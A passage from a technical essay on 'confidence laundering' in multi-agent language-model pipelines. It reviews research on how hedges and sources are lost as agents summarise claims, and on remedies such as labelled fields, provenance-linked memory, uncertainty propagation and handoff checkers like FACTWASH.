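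The expert tool's reply may or may not be circular in this sense. If the expert model takes the agent's claim as given and explains why the supplier would have wanted to stop, its reply presupposes the claim. If its training data included the supplier's announcement that it would retire the part, its "yes" affects the claim's status without presupposing the claim. The software can't distinguish the two replies, since both are the same word and the same type of statement. But statements of the same type can still corroborate each other, as the testimony of two witnesses can in a trial.

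Demanding proof of every tool's reliability before using it would be too strict, because whatever we used to check the tool would also need checking, and so on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* warns that we risk radical scepticism if we require ourselves to know a source is reliable before we can learn anything from it.

### What a second model can add

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that even an ideal language model produces propositions and never observations. But the expert model's reply can be evidence even though the model has not looked at the production line. Suppose we test it on parts whose status we know, and it answers "stopped" for 80 percent of discontinued parts and 20 percent of parts still in production. If we start from even odds that a part is discontinued, the answer "stopped" should raise that probability to 80 percent. We established these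 error rates independently, so using them arguably passes the paper's own test for a validated rule. Recording the reply as certain, instead of 80 percent likely, would be laundering.

The expert's rates would be much worse for events after its training ended. Its answer may also add little to the agent's own, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

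*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got the same question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident errors, in a small comparison of 46 questions. It concludes that agreement between different companies' models is not in itself evidence of correctness. That conclusion is too strong. Suppose two models are each right 80 percent of the time and choose the same wrong option in 87 percent of the cases where both are wrong. If they fail independently, both are wrong 4 percent of the time, and an answer they agree on is right about 95 percent of the time. If they tend to fail together, so that both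 are wrong 15 percent of the time, an agreed answer is still right about 85 percent of the time, so agreement justifies a small increase in confidence.

### Whether a relay can pass on more than it has

Philosophers who study testimony ask more generally whether listeners can come to know something from a speaker who doesn't know it. On the "transmission view", set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they can't. If that view is right and language models know nothing, nobody could gain knowledge just by taking a model's word.

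The philosopher Jennifer Lackey challenged this view with the case of Stella, a schoolteacher who believes in creationism on faith. Stella accepts that the scientific evidence is against her and thinks she should teach what the evidence supports. After consulting reliable books, she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, so she doesn't know it, but her pupils seem to learn it from her.

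Defenders of the transmission view reply that someone earlier in the chain, such as the scientists behind Stella's books, did know. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, designed a case to block this reply. A devout physicist observes a particle whose existence contradicts a tenet of his faith. Two other physicists, also devout, repeat the experiment and confirm the result for a journal, and Stella teaches it to her class. Neither the physicists nor Stella believe it, yet the pupils apparently come to know it. The philosopher Tyler Burge answers that the knowledge belongs to the chain as a whole. Carter and Nickel doubt we need to say this, since a scientific instrument can report its readings in ordinary language and inform people without knowing anything.

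If Lackey is right that a speaker's statements need only be reliable, then even if a language model has no beliefs, that is no reason to reject what it writes. But in both cases the warrant still comes from evidence, which the experiments and the books supply, and only the belief is missing. So a relay may pass on knowledge that it doesn't have, but it can't pass on more evidence than it received or gathered.

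Another of Lackey's cases is closer to confidence laundering. An eye doctor gives Persia drops and warns her that she won't be able to trust her eyesight for three hours. The doctor is usually right, but this time the drops have no such effect. Persia ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park and later tells her friend Fred, who knows nothing about the drops. Lackey argues that Fred now knows there was a badger, even though Persia had no good reason to dismiss the warning and so her own belief was unjustified.

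Persia doesn't tell Fred about the warning that her eyes are unreliable, much as a summariser might delete the word "unverified". The case seems to show that deleting a caveat can create justification, since Fred may well be reasonable in believing her. But Persia still laundered the claim, because nobody had tested her eyes and Fred is more confident than he would have been had he heard the warning. The warning was wrong only by luck, and someone who always left out such warnings would often mislead their friends, even if the friends were reasonable to believe them. Similarly, a planner may be reasonable in trusting a record that contains no caveats, even though the summariser should have kept them.

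### The comparison with Gettier cases

In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge, because it may be true only by luck. A common example is someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Romanchuk and Bondar call semantic laundering an "architectural realization" of this problem, one that agent software produces systematically.

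The comparison is loose. A Gettier case requires a true belief, but "High risk" may be false. It also requires a justified belief, whereas a laundered claim has only been wrongly recorded by the software as well supported. The comparison does fit when the planner has good reason to trust the expert tool and the tool's guess happens to be right, because the planner then has a justified true belief that isn't knowledge.

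Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that labelling tools by their role would remove the conditions for Gettier cases. But suppose a clerk enters the wrong part number in the supplier's database and marks our part as discontinued. That same afternoon, the supplier really does discontinue it. The planner then queries the database and gets an answer that is true only by luck, even though no language model was involved.

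### Observers, computations and generators

The labels would still prevent some laundering. Romanchuk and Bondar sort tools into three types:

| Type | What it does | Examples | Can its output count as an observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Reports the state of the outside world | Sensor, database query | Yes |
| Computation | Transforms existing observations by fixed rules | Sorting, filtering | Yes |
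| Generator | Produces new statements | Language model | No |

If a developer labels "risk_assessor" as a generator, the software will no longer log "High risk" as an observation. This simple change corrects a real mistake. Romanchuk and Bondar describe it as judging a claim by its content rather than the channel it came through, but their sample code sets a claim's strength mainly by the type of tool that returned it. In practice, the code still judges claims by channel, though in more detail, and it fails when one tool returns claims of very different quality.

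Some experimental evidence suggests that the kind of tool affects a model's confidence, though it supports a different division of tools. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with tools, and after training to use tools. They compared its confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions. On HotpotQA, web search raised its average confidence in wrong answers from 86 to 91 percent, and training raised it to 97. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a tool for running code lowered it from 97 to 92 percent, and training lowered it to 87.

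Xuan and colleagues therefore separate "evidence tools", such as web search, from "verification tools", such as code interpreters and calculators. Web search, which probably counts as an observer in the other scheme, is the tool that made the model more overconfident. The comparison is imperfect because the model used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, where its confidence was already too high to rise much.

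A proof checker is hard to place in the three types. Suppose a language model writes a mathematical proof and a program such as Lean checks every step. The proof began as a guess, but passing the check justifies more confidence in it because the program applies validated rules. Yet the sample code treats a generator's output as "always weak", and a computation is supposed to transform observations, but a generated proof is not an observation. The scheme needs a rule that lets a successful check override the generator label, but only for what the program checked. For example, a valid proof that the factory will run out of parts on 3 May, assuming a stock of 400 units, is not evidence that the factory has 400 units.

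Web search causes the opposite problem. In the example of the fictional town, a search tool would accurately report that the pages give 1204 as the founding date, but this is an observation about the pages. Labelling the tool an observer would present repeated hearsay as an observation about the town.

Databases can also contain text that a model wrote. A query to the memory store in the supplier example would accurately return the unhedged record "Supplier stopped production". *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that such a record should have no more authority than the source it came from. A single label for the whole database can't ensure this, because the database may also hold figures from a warehouse scanner.

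*Normative Admissibility Framework for Agent Speech Acts* (Romanchuk, 2026), a draft specification that expired in July 2026, contains two rules that conflict in this case. One gives database records a confidence of 1.0 and treats them as strong evidence. The other requires software to mark tool output as "inferred" if it contains text generated by a language model. "Supplier stopped production" falls under both because it is a database record written by a language model. To apply the second rule, the software needs provenance for each record, not just a type for each tool.

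Asking a model to infer a source's type from the text is risky. Jiao and colleagues had twelve models label the sources in a chain of reports. GPT-4o mini mistook 41 of 60 relayed reports for first-hand testimony even when the prompt listed who had told whom, though four of the models made no mistakes.

Even when each piece of evidence is labeled correctly, software can allow unsupported claims if it combines the labels badly. In Romanchuk's draft, the strongest item in a group of factual evidence sets the strength of the whole group. Suppose the planner has a confirmed record that the warehouse holds 400 units and a model's guess that the supplier has stopped making the part. The group counts as strong because of the stock record, so the planner is allowed to state as fact that the supplier has stopped making the part. To prevent this, somebody has to decide which evidence bears on which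 claim. That requires interpreting the claims, which the draft was designed to avoid.

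## Keeping source and doubt attached to a claim

An agent can take account of doubts about a claim only if the handoff conveys them. The handoff can do this through the wording of the claim, a labelled field, a link to the original text, a number or a trace of a model's internal state. The table shows what the planner in the supplier example might receive in each case.

| Carrier | What the planner receives | How the planner can use it |
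|---|---|---|
| Wording | "One trade report suggests the supplier may have stopped making the part. Nobody has asked the supplier." | Read it like any other text |
| Labelled fields | Claim: supplier has stopped making the part. Source: one trade report. Certainty: unconfirmed. Date: 3 March. | Read it, or let ordinary code act on a field |
| Full record | The same fields, the report's exact words and a list of the agents that handled the claim | Find out where the claim changed |
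| Link | "Supplier stopped production", with a link to the stored report | Open the report |
| Number | "Supplier stopped production", 0.6 | Compare it with a threshold |
| Internal state | "Supplier stopped production", with a list of values from inside the search agent's model | Use it only with a component built to interpret it |

### What a doubt is about

An uncertainty signal can be passed on unchanged and still mislead the agent that receives it. In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) survey how these signals move through software built on language models. They point out that a signal means little unless the receiver knows what it is about, whose uncertainty it expresses and what kind of decision it can support. Suppose the search agent reports 0.9 because it is fairly sure that it has read the trade report correctly. If the planner takes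 0.9 as the probability that the supplier has stopped making the part, it has misunderstood what the number measures. If only half of such reports turn out to be right, the correct probability is closer to 0.5.

Xia and colleagues sort the options by where the uncertainty is used. Some signals stay within a single request to a model, as when uncertainty about the next word affects which word the model picks. Others pass between the components of a system, and others reach people. If a signal is lost between components, it stays lost for everyone further along, so a manager who reviews the planner's order can't see a doubt that the memory store dropped.

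Xia and colleagues also observe that more detailed signals are harder to pass on. Almost any component can accept a single confidence score, but far fewer can use a range of probabilities or a structured diagnosis. The same trade-off applies to the carriers in the table, since any agent can read a sentence but very few can use another model's internal state.

### Asking the summariser to keep the hedge

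The easiest thing to change is the prompt. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon started with a prompt that asks a model to extract durable facts for a memory store. Kwon then added an instruction to keep any hedge, attribution or sign that a remark was casual, and to "never upgrade a tentative claim into a settled fact".

When the information about Alice's access rights was hedged hearsay, the new prompt cut wrong grants from 45 to 10 percent of decisions and raised escalations from 35 to 70 percent. All other decisions stayed at 20 percent, so the prompt in effect replaced wrong grants with requests for help, not with correct decisions. This is a good exchange if somebody is available to help. In the supplier example, the planner would ask a buyer to phone the supplier, but if no buyer responds, the factory may run out of parts.

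The prompt did not weaken firm statements. When the input was confidently worded and came from an authoritative source, the agent wrongly granted no requests and escalated none. By contrast, when Kwon told agents to distrust their memory, all five models escalated every request, even when the record was correct.

This is a small test. The paper doesn't state how many decisions it involved or which model made them, and the summariser still removed some hedges. Keeping a hedge may not be enough either, because most of Kwon's agents treated "reportedly" as fact. Kwon recommends restating the claim so that the statement itself is tentative, but the prompt only requires the model to keep the hedges it finds. "The supplier has reportedly stopped making the part" would satisfy the prompt, but "It is unconfirmed whether the supplier still makes the part, though one trade report suggests not" would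 probably be safer.

Careful wording does not protect against a source that confidently states a falsehood. Kwon attributed the false claim about Alice to four invented authorities, including a security audit and the human resources department. With each one, all five models granted 83 percent of requests.

### Labelled fields

In many languages, grammar requires speakers to mark whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from somebody else. English makes these markers optional, and Kwon suggests in *Explicit, Not Longer* that this is why a summariser can easily delete them. A memory store can require this information by giving every record a field for the source and another for certainty.

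The idea came from a failed repair, in which Kwon had a model put missing doubts back into notes before another step compressed them. The compression removed most of the doubts again. Doubts that the model happened to put on a labelled line survived in three of four cases, while those it put in brackets survived in none of four.

Eight notes are too few to prove much, so Kwon ran a controlled experiment, which also produced the earlier figures for bracketed remarks. It used 60 invented claims on subjects such as office projects, medicine and the news. Each claim appeared once with its source and certainty in brackets and once with the same information in labelled fields. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 compressed both forms, eight notes at a time, to at most 25 or 12 words, and a separate call to the same model judged whether the doubt had survived. Three repeats at each length gave 360 trials of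 each form per model.

| Result | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt survived, labelled fields | 30.3% | 56.1% |
| Doubt survived, brackets | 14.4% | 40.8% |
| Difference, from unrounded figures | 15.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Claims that did better with fields | 37 | 30 |
| Claims that did better with brackets | 2 | 8 |
| Claims with no difference | 21 | 22 |

At the 25-word limit, fields cut the share of claims that Haiku stored as plain fact from 28 to 11 percent. But even with fields, about 70 percent of Haiku's records across both limits lost either the doubt or the whole claim. Kwon doesn't claim a benefit at looser limits, where the difference was small.

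Kwon then wrote 60 more claims and, before testing them on Haiku, publicly predicted that fields would beat brackets by 8 to 25 points. Fields won by 15.6 points, with 38 claims favouring fields and one favouring brackets. The replication was important because Kwon had written 50 of the original 60 claims after seeing that the first ten showed a difference of 3.7 points on each model, too small to distinguish from chance. Kwon could therefore have chosen examples that suited the theory, even unintentionally.

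The replication leaves some doubt about the result. Kwon wrote both sets of claims, and the models that judged the compressed text were all Claude models. Kwon also labelled 50 of the stored records by hand and agreed with the model's judgement on 43 of them.

### Labels, layout and length

Unlike brackets, labelled fields name each piece of information and put it on its own line. They also make the note slightly longer. Kwon tested four more forms to separate the effects of these differences. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of records that still included the doubt.

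| Change | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding labels | +9.7 | +12.8 |
| Removing the brackets | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| Using full sentences instead of short phrases | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Removing the brackets and using separate lines | +6.1 | +2.5 |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence | +0.8 | −10.3 |

Labels clearly helped both models, while length helped neither. The extra sentence appears to have harmed Sonnet's records, but a second scoring method that used no language model showed a gain, so Kwon doesn't claim harm. Most surprisingly, full sentences had the largest effect for Haiku and almost none for Sonnet. If Kwon had tested only one model, the results would have supported a confident explanation that was wrong for the other.

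A developer may not need fields to get this benefit. If the changes are added up, a note in full sentences ("This came from a trade report. It is unconfirmed.") kept the doubt in about 34 percent of Haiku's records and 54 percent of Sonnet's. Kwon couldn't detect a difference between these results and those for fields. Fields are easier to check, because a simple program can tell whether they are filled in but would struggle to recognise every way of expressing doubt in English. The program can't so easily tell whether an entry is right. If an agent enters "certainty: confirmed" beside a rumour, the record is more dangerous than one with an empty field, even though it looks better.

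This experiment is also in tension with Kwon's earlier one. A labelled record states the claim flatly and puts the doubt underneath, and agents in the access tests often ignored an "unverified" tag on that kind of assertion. The experiment with fields measured whether a reader could tell that a claim was doubtful when asked about exactly that, not whether an agent would pay attention to the doubt when making a decision. It may be best to express the doubt in the claim field too, by writing "One trade report suggests the supplier may have stopped making the part", and still fill in the source and certainty. Kwon's experiments didn't test this combination.

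### When sources disagree

A single source field works poorly when two sources conflict. In one of Kwon's examples, the sales team said the Helsinki office was responsible for a client, while the account plan listed Berlin. Both had to go into one field, which produced the kind of crowded phrase fields are meant to avoid. Three of the six claims on which fields did worst involved conflicting sources. Across all seven claims with conflicting sources, the advantage of fields was about 12 points on Haiku and close to zero on Sonnet.

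Suppose the trade report says that the supplier has stopped making the part, but a distributor's catalogue still lists it. The record could have one entry for each source, with its date and what it supports, and a third entry stating that nobody has asked the supplier. The planner could see that the catalogue is newer than the report, or that the distributor may be selling old stock. Separate entries would also show when two reports share an origin, so the planner doesn't count them twice. Kwon suggests allowing more than one source but hasn't tested whether such a record survives compression.

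### Sending a full record with each claim

Kwon's experiment involved one compression. Cao and Dou tested a fuller record over five handoffs, using the same unsupported claims and small open models as in their text-only chains. Each agent received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and a history of the agents that had handled it, and had to return all of these as labelled fields in JSON.

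After five agents, 95.73 percent of the claims in the mixed chain were still equivalent to the originals, compared with 31.3 percent when agents passed on only text. In the single-model chains, the figures were 96.95 percent and 62.7 percent. Unsupported additions fell to 3 percent of the final output in the mixed chain and 2 percent in the single-model chains.

The details about source and status survived less well than the claims. Cao and Dou counted a record as complete only if the agent returned valid JSON containing a claim and correctly repeated the status, source, evidence and history. In the mixed chain, at least 99.67 percent of records were complete at every stage except Mistral's, where 64.60 percent were. In the single-model chains, between 84 and 94 percent were complete at each stage.

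Granite, the last agent in the mixed chain, scored 99.93 percent. Cao and Dou scored each agent against the record it had received, so this score doesn't show that Granite repaired Mistral's damage. If Mistral had changed a claim's status to "supported", Granite would have earned full marks for copying that status.

We can still work out limits on the share of records that stayed complete at every stage. In the mixed chain, the share is at most 64.60 percent, the pass rate at Mistral's stage, and the few failures at other stages could lower it only to about 64.2 percent. In the single-model chains, it is between 52 percent, if failures at different stages all affected different records, and 84 percent, if they affected the same ones. So even when nearly all the claims kept their meaning, a substantial share lost part of their record.

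The published score doesn't separate harmless errors from confidence laundering. A record fails if an agent merely miscounts the handoffs, and it also fails if an agent changes a claim's status from unsupported to supported.

### Copying a claim instead of rewriting it

The agents with records differed from the text-only agents in two ways. They had information about the claim's source and lack of support, and they had to enter the claim in a field instead of writing a plain summary. Either difference could have kept the claim intact.

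The results suggest that the agents mostly copied the claim. Cao and Dou measured how far each output's meaning had moved from the original, with 0 meaning no change. With a record, the average for the first three agents in the mixed chain was 0.000, as we would expect if they reproduced the claim almost word for word. Without a record, it was 0.019 after the first agent and 0.057 after the third.

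Zeng's chains also kept nearly all their facts without any information about sources, when a strong model had precise instructions to copy them. Cao and Dou could have separated the effects by sending the same JSON with only the claim in it. They leave measuring each part's contribution to future work, so the experiment doesn't show that knowing a claim's source makes an agent more careful with it. The record does convey that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts a claim, which a copy of the claim alone can't.

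If copying explains most of the gain, a developer could have ordinary software do the copying. The software would pass the claim and its record along unchanged, and each agent would add its own notes beside them. With this setup, Mistral could not have damaged the source field.

Copying a claim's source and status is not enough when an agent draws a conclusion. "Order 400 parts from another firm" appears nowhere in the trade report, so the planner has to create a new record that lists the claims behind the order. It also has to work out how certain the conclusion is. Copying the status of the strongest claim would launder the weaker ones, which is the flaw in Romanchuk's draft.

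Agents built by different firms also have to agree on what the fields mean. A developer could send these records through common protocols such as MCP, which connects agents to tools, or A2A, which connects agents to one another, because both can carry structured data. But "certainty: high" might mean at one firm that the agent was confident and at another that an employee had checked. Xia and colleagues recommend making uncertainty part of the agreed interface between components, rather than optional extra data, and stating what the uncertainty is about and what it is for.

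### Memory that keeps the original text

Several recent designs for agent memory keep the original text as well as the short version. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace agents' evidence, proposes treating each memory as evidence with an origin, a history of changes and conditions under which it remains valid. The supplier record would then include the trade report, both rewrites and perhaps a deadline for rechecking the claim.

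*From Lossy to Verified* (2026) describes a store with two levels. The lower level holds the full history in unchangeable pages of about 1,000 tokens. The upper level holds short summaries, each linked to the pages behind it. An agent searches the summaries because they are quick to read, and can open the pages when it needs more detail. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) similarly stores the source evidence in unchangeable form before deriving any facts from it.

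Links let an agent recover a doubt that was lost, but only if it has a reason to follow them. The same is true of the original messages that Zep keeps.

Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, add a rule that an answer may cite only evidence the agent has actually opened. This should help with research agents that cite pages they have barely seen. Zhu and Wu state that the rule makes fabrication structurally impossible. That claim is too strong, because the rule can't ensure that an answer represents its sources correctly. An agent could open the trade report, read "may have stopped" and still write that the supplier has stopped.

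Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, go further by dividing memory into different types of item. Their system, MEMIR, stores exact passages from a conversation, cues such as names and dates that help with searching, and claims that a language model has written. Only claims can serve as facts, and every claim or cue x has to meet the condition

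∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S,

where S is the set of stored passages and sup(x) is the set of passages that support x. In words, each item must be linked to at least one exact passage.

The condition guarantees that a claim links to a passage, but not that the two match. "Supplier stopped production" would meet it if MEMIR linked the claim to "One trade report suggests the supplier may have stopped making the part". However, MEMIR sends the linked passages along with the claim to the model that writes the answer, so that model would also receive the original "may". The model is also instructed to reply that the evidence is insufficient when the records don't answer the question.

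Jin and colleagues tested MEMIR with GPT-4.1 mini on BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions about 20 long conversations. MEMIR's average score was 48.3 out of 100, compared with 40.7 for the next best system and 37.1 for mem0. It scored 37.5 on questions that the system should decline to answer, compared with 25.0 for the next best, and 32.3 on questions about contradictory statements, compared with 20.6. These are clear improvements, but the scores are still low on the tasks where recognising doubt matters most, and they are imprecise because each category has only 40 questions on average. On another benchmark, LoCoMo, MEMIR led on most measures, but not on all of those for questions that combine several facts.

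Joshi reports that Eywa reached 90 percent accuracy on LoCoMo with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But LoCoMo, like any test that marks only the answer, doesn't penalise a store for dropping hedges. To find out whether these designs prevent laundering, researchers would need to put hedged claims into them and check what they return, as Kwon did with mem0.

### Carrying numbers along a chain

A numeric confidence score takes up little space, and ordinary code can combine it with others. But a score for each step can leave out doubts from earlier steps, because an agent may be very sure of its own step while relying on a doubtful one.

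Researchers have proposed two main ways to deal with this. One is to combine the uncertainty of all the steps into one score for the chain. Shi and colleagues count SAUP (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) as an example. Suppose three steps have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1. Their plain average is 0.27, which partly hides the weak step. If the middle step matters most and gets half the weight, the average rises to 0.35. The result depends heavily on choosing sensible weights.

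The other way is to model how uncertainty passes from one step to the next, which is how Shi and colleagues classify UProp, published by Duan and colleagues in 2025. The boundary between the groups isn't sharp, since Shi and colleagues list a later paper by Zhao's team in the second one. Xia and colleagues describe methods that divide a step's uncertainty into a local part and an inherited part. Information theory offers an exact way to make such a division. If X is an earlier decision and Y a later one, then

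H(Y) = H(Y|X) + I(X;Y).

H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the later decision. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once we know the earlier decision, and the mutual information, I(X;Y), is how much knowing the earlier decision reduces the uncertainty on average.

Suppose the trade report is ambiguous, and the search agent is equally likely to conclude that it refers to our part or to a different one. The planner orders a replacement with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The overall probability of an order is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Once the planner knows the search agent's conclusion, 0.47 bits remain, and the other 0.53 bits are inherited from the search agent. A planner that receives only "the report refers to our part" would miss more than half of the uncertainty about whether it should order a replacement.

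A score for the whole chain can help a supervisor decide which runs to review, but it doesn't reach the next agent unless the software sends it. The score measures how much the agents' decisions could vary, not how likely they are to be wrong. If the trade report is false but clearly written, every agent may read it the same way each time. The entropy will then be close to zero, and the planner will still order parts it doesn't need.

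### Passing on a model's internal state

Shi and colleagues argue that a single number leaves out why a decision was uncertain, so the receiver can't tell whether to search again, ask the user or consult another tool. They therefore propose sending latent uncertainty, which comes from the model's hidden states. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text, and it can contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in the model's written output.

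The simplest way for a developer to use hidden states is to train a small program, called a probe, to turn them into a risk score. A more elaborate option is to convert them into a few artificial "words" and add these to the next model's input. A developer could also pass some of the internal values directly to the next model.

In the same HotpotQA experiment with the small Qwen-1.5B model, Shi and colleagues tested whether hidden states contain useful information. They compared how well a receiver could predict the "uncertain" labels from different kinds of information. They had based these labels on 20 sampled answers to each question. Guessing would score an AUROC of 0.5.

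| What the receiver had | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| The answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| The answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The answer and information from the hidden state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

Hidden states did best by a clear margin, and probes generally worked better on the model's later layers. The description in words did much better than the score, which is encouraging for developers who can send only text.

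The accuracy figures are less impressive given how many of the questions were probably uncertain. In a separate analysis of 600 questions, Shi and colleagues classed about 79 percent as highly uncertain. If the test in the table had a similar mix, a receiver that always answered "uncertain" would have been right about 79 percent of the time, matching the accuracy achieved with the description in words and beating the accuracy achieved with the score. AUROC is the better guide here because an uneven mix of questions doesn't inflate it in this way.

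The test also doesn't show that a single number is too simple to convey doubt. Shi and colleagues created the labels by applying a cut-off to one number, the entropy of the 20 answers. A receiver given that number would have scored perfectly. The score in the table did badly because it was a poor estimate. A developer could run a probe on the search agent's hidden state and send only the resulting score, and the planner would do just as well on this test. A probe also avoids sampling 20 answers to every question, which takes a lot of time and computing power.

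Passing on the whole hidden state might still be worthwhile if it helped the receiver choose the right response, such as searching again instead of asking the user, but the experiment didn't test this. Shi and colleagues report that an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in every receiving model they tried. That result is closer to what a pipeline needs, but it doesn't show that the signal has to be a hidden state.

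A developer who rents a model over the internet usually can't see its hidden states, and one model can't use another's hidden states without some form of translation. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that these problems limit the method in systems that use closed models or mix several. They also suggest adding a readable summary whenever people need to inspect the system, since people can't read hidden states.

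Even a perfect reading of the search agent's internal state would leave out much of what the planner needs. The search agent may be certain, and correct, that the trade report announces a stoppage. Its internal state would then show little uncertainty, even though the claim of a stoppage rests on one report and nobody has phoned the supplier.

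## Checking claims at each handoff or against a second source

Labeling a claim "unverified" lets the planner know that nobody has checked it, but doesn't check it. Software can compare an agent's figures with the correct ones before the next agent uses them, or a stored record with the text it came from. An agent can also consult an outside source, such as the supplier. These checks catch different errors, and they add expense, delay or needless requests for human help.

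### Checks between agents

Singh and Pawar tested where to put checks in their financial pipeline, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and the same 346 wrong figures. One version had no checks, one had a single check after the last agent, and one had a check at every handoff. Each check was an ordinary program that compared numbers in the text with known correct values, allowing a difference of 2 percent. The checks at handoffs also attached a correction for the next agent.

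| Result | No check | Check at the end | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no wrong figures left | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Wrong figures corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of checks in a pipeline matters more than whether there are any. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because no agent came after the end check to correct the errors it detected. The end check's gain of 2.3 points is probably chance variation between runs. A fairer test would have sent the report back to the writer with a list of the errors.

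Errors are easier to detect at the first handoff, where a program can compare a wrong figure directly with the correct one. After the analyst's stage, the program may have to redo a calculation, and after the writer's stage, there may be no number left to compare. The first check found nearly all the errors that the three checks found together.

Singh and Pawar therefore advise developers to add the first check before any other. But their results suggest that the second check was useful too, although nobody ran the pipeline with the first check alone. After the first check, 70.2 percent of the wrong figures still appeared in the analyst's text, compared with 92.2 percent without checks. After the second, 24.6 percent appeared in the writer's text, compared with 65.9 percent without checks. The first check had already found at least 174 of the 179 errors that the second found, so the second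 probably helped by repeating corrections that the analyst hadn't made.

The checks used no language model, added about 0.9 seconds in total and flagged only one correct value in 266 interventions. However, in 87 of the 266 cases the next agent removed the wrong figure without adding the right one, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for the lower quality score. The score measured only internal consistency, so a consistent report built on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap. It was also noisy, since the version with the end check scored 0.28 points higher than the version without checks, even though the end check changed nothing in the report.

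These results are probably the best case for such checks. The program already had the correct values, whereas a developer with a new question must first find the right figure in the filings. A claim about a supplier's production line may have no reference document. Most of the injected errors were also large, and a check with a 2 percent tolerance can't catch an error of 1 percent. Singh and Pawar suggest placing checks where parallel branches merge and before anything enters a memory store, but they tested only one straight chain of four agents.

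### How FACTWASH compares a record with its source

A program that matches numbers won't notice when "may have stopped" becomes "stopped". FACTWASH, the checker that Kwon used on the Enron emails and on mem0, looks for this kind of change. It doesn't judge whether a claim is true. It compares a new memory record with the text behind it, as follows:

1. For each sentence in the record, it finds the source sentence that shares the most content words. If no sentence matches well enough, it marks the record "uncheckable" instead of passing it.
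2. It searches the matching source text for words on its lists of hedges, attributions, negations, conditions and dates. For hedges it also reads the neighbouring sentences, since people write things like "Alice has admin. Not sure though."
3. It looks for the same kind of word in the record. If the source has a hedge and the record has none, it reports strengthened certainty. If the source credits somebody and the record doesn't, it reports a dropped attribution.
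4. It runs two checks on arithmetic, which flag a stored total if the numbers behind it are missing or no longer add up.
5. It passes the record, passes it with flags, asks for a rewrite or rejects it, and shows the evidence for each flag.

The search agent wrote, "One trade report suggests the supplier may have stopped making the part." The record, "Supplier stopped production," shares "supplier" and "stopped" with that sentence but omits "may" and the report. FACTWASH should flag both omissions if its lists include the relevant words. It wouldn't flag the change from "the part" to all production, because it doesn't check whether a claim has become broader.

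A developer should also keep the search agent's original sentence and check the memory record against it. The summariser dropped the reference to the trade report before the claim reached the memory store, so a check against the summary alone would restore the "may" but not that reference.

### Why word lists miss many hedges

Precision is the share of flagged records that deserve a flag, and recall is the share of bad records that the checker flags. Precision was 0.73 and recall 0.95 on the records Kwon used to tune FACTWASH, but precision was 0.34 on the Enron emails. The checker caught 29 percent of hedges and attributions worded differently from those on its lists.

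English has a fairly small set of explicit negations but many more ways to express doubt or credit a source. On sentences that other researchers had annotated, the lists found 94 percent of negations, 66 percent of hedges and 49 percent of attributions. Kwon added 40 terms to catch a set of unusual phrasings. Recall on that set rose from 25 to 92 percent, but it was 14 percent on a similar set written afterwards. Three more rounds of additions raised recall on the second set to 29 percent, or from two to four of its 14 cases. The lists still missed "overheard" and "my sense is".

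A language model handles unfamiliar wording better than FACTWASH does. On a set of 46 records with unusual phrasings, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 92 percent of the misleading ones and FACTWASH found 58 percent. But on 44 ordinary records, Haiku found only 30 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 found 50 percent, compared with 95 percent for FACTWASH. The models often passed a record because its "core fact" had survived, which is the mistake the check is supposed to catch. The comparison on ordinary records favours FACTWASH, since its recall and precision there were measured on its tuning data, and a better prompt might help the models.

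False alarms are the main drawback of the word lists. Judging by its precision and recall on the ordinary records, FACTWASH flagged about 7 of the 24 harmless ones. At the same rates, a store of 1,000 records in which 20 had lost a hedge would produce about 305 flags, only 19 of them correct. Kwon recommends reviewing flagged records instead of blocking them, but a reviewer of such a store would spend most of their time reading harmless ones.

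### When the next summary undoes the repair

Finding a lost hedge helps only if the repaired note reaches the agent that makes the decision. In the failed repair that led Kwon to test labelled fields, a model repaired eight of ten notes, which increased input tokens by 23.4 percent. The next compression removed most of the restored doubts, so none of the final verdicts changed.

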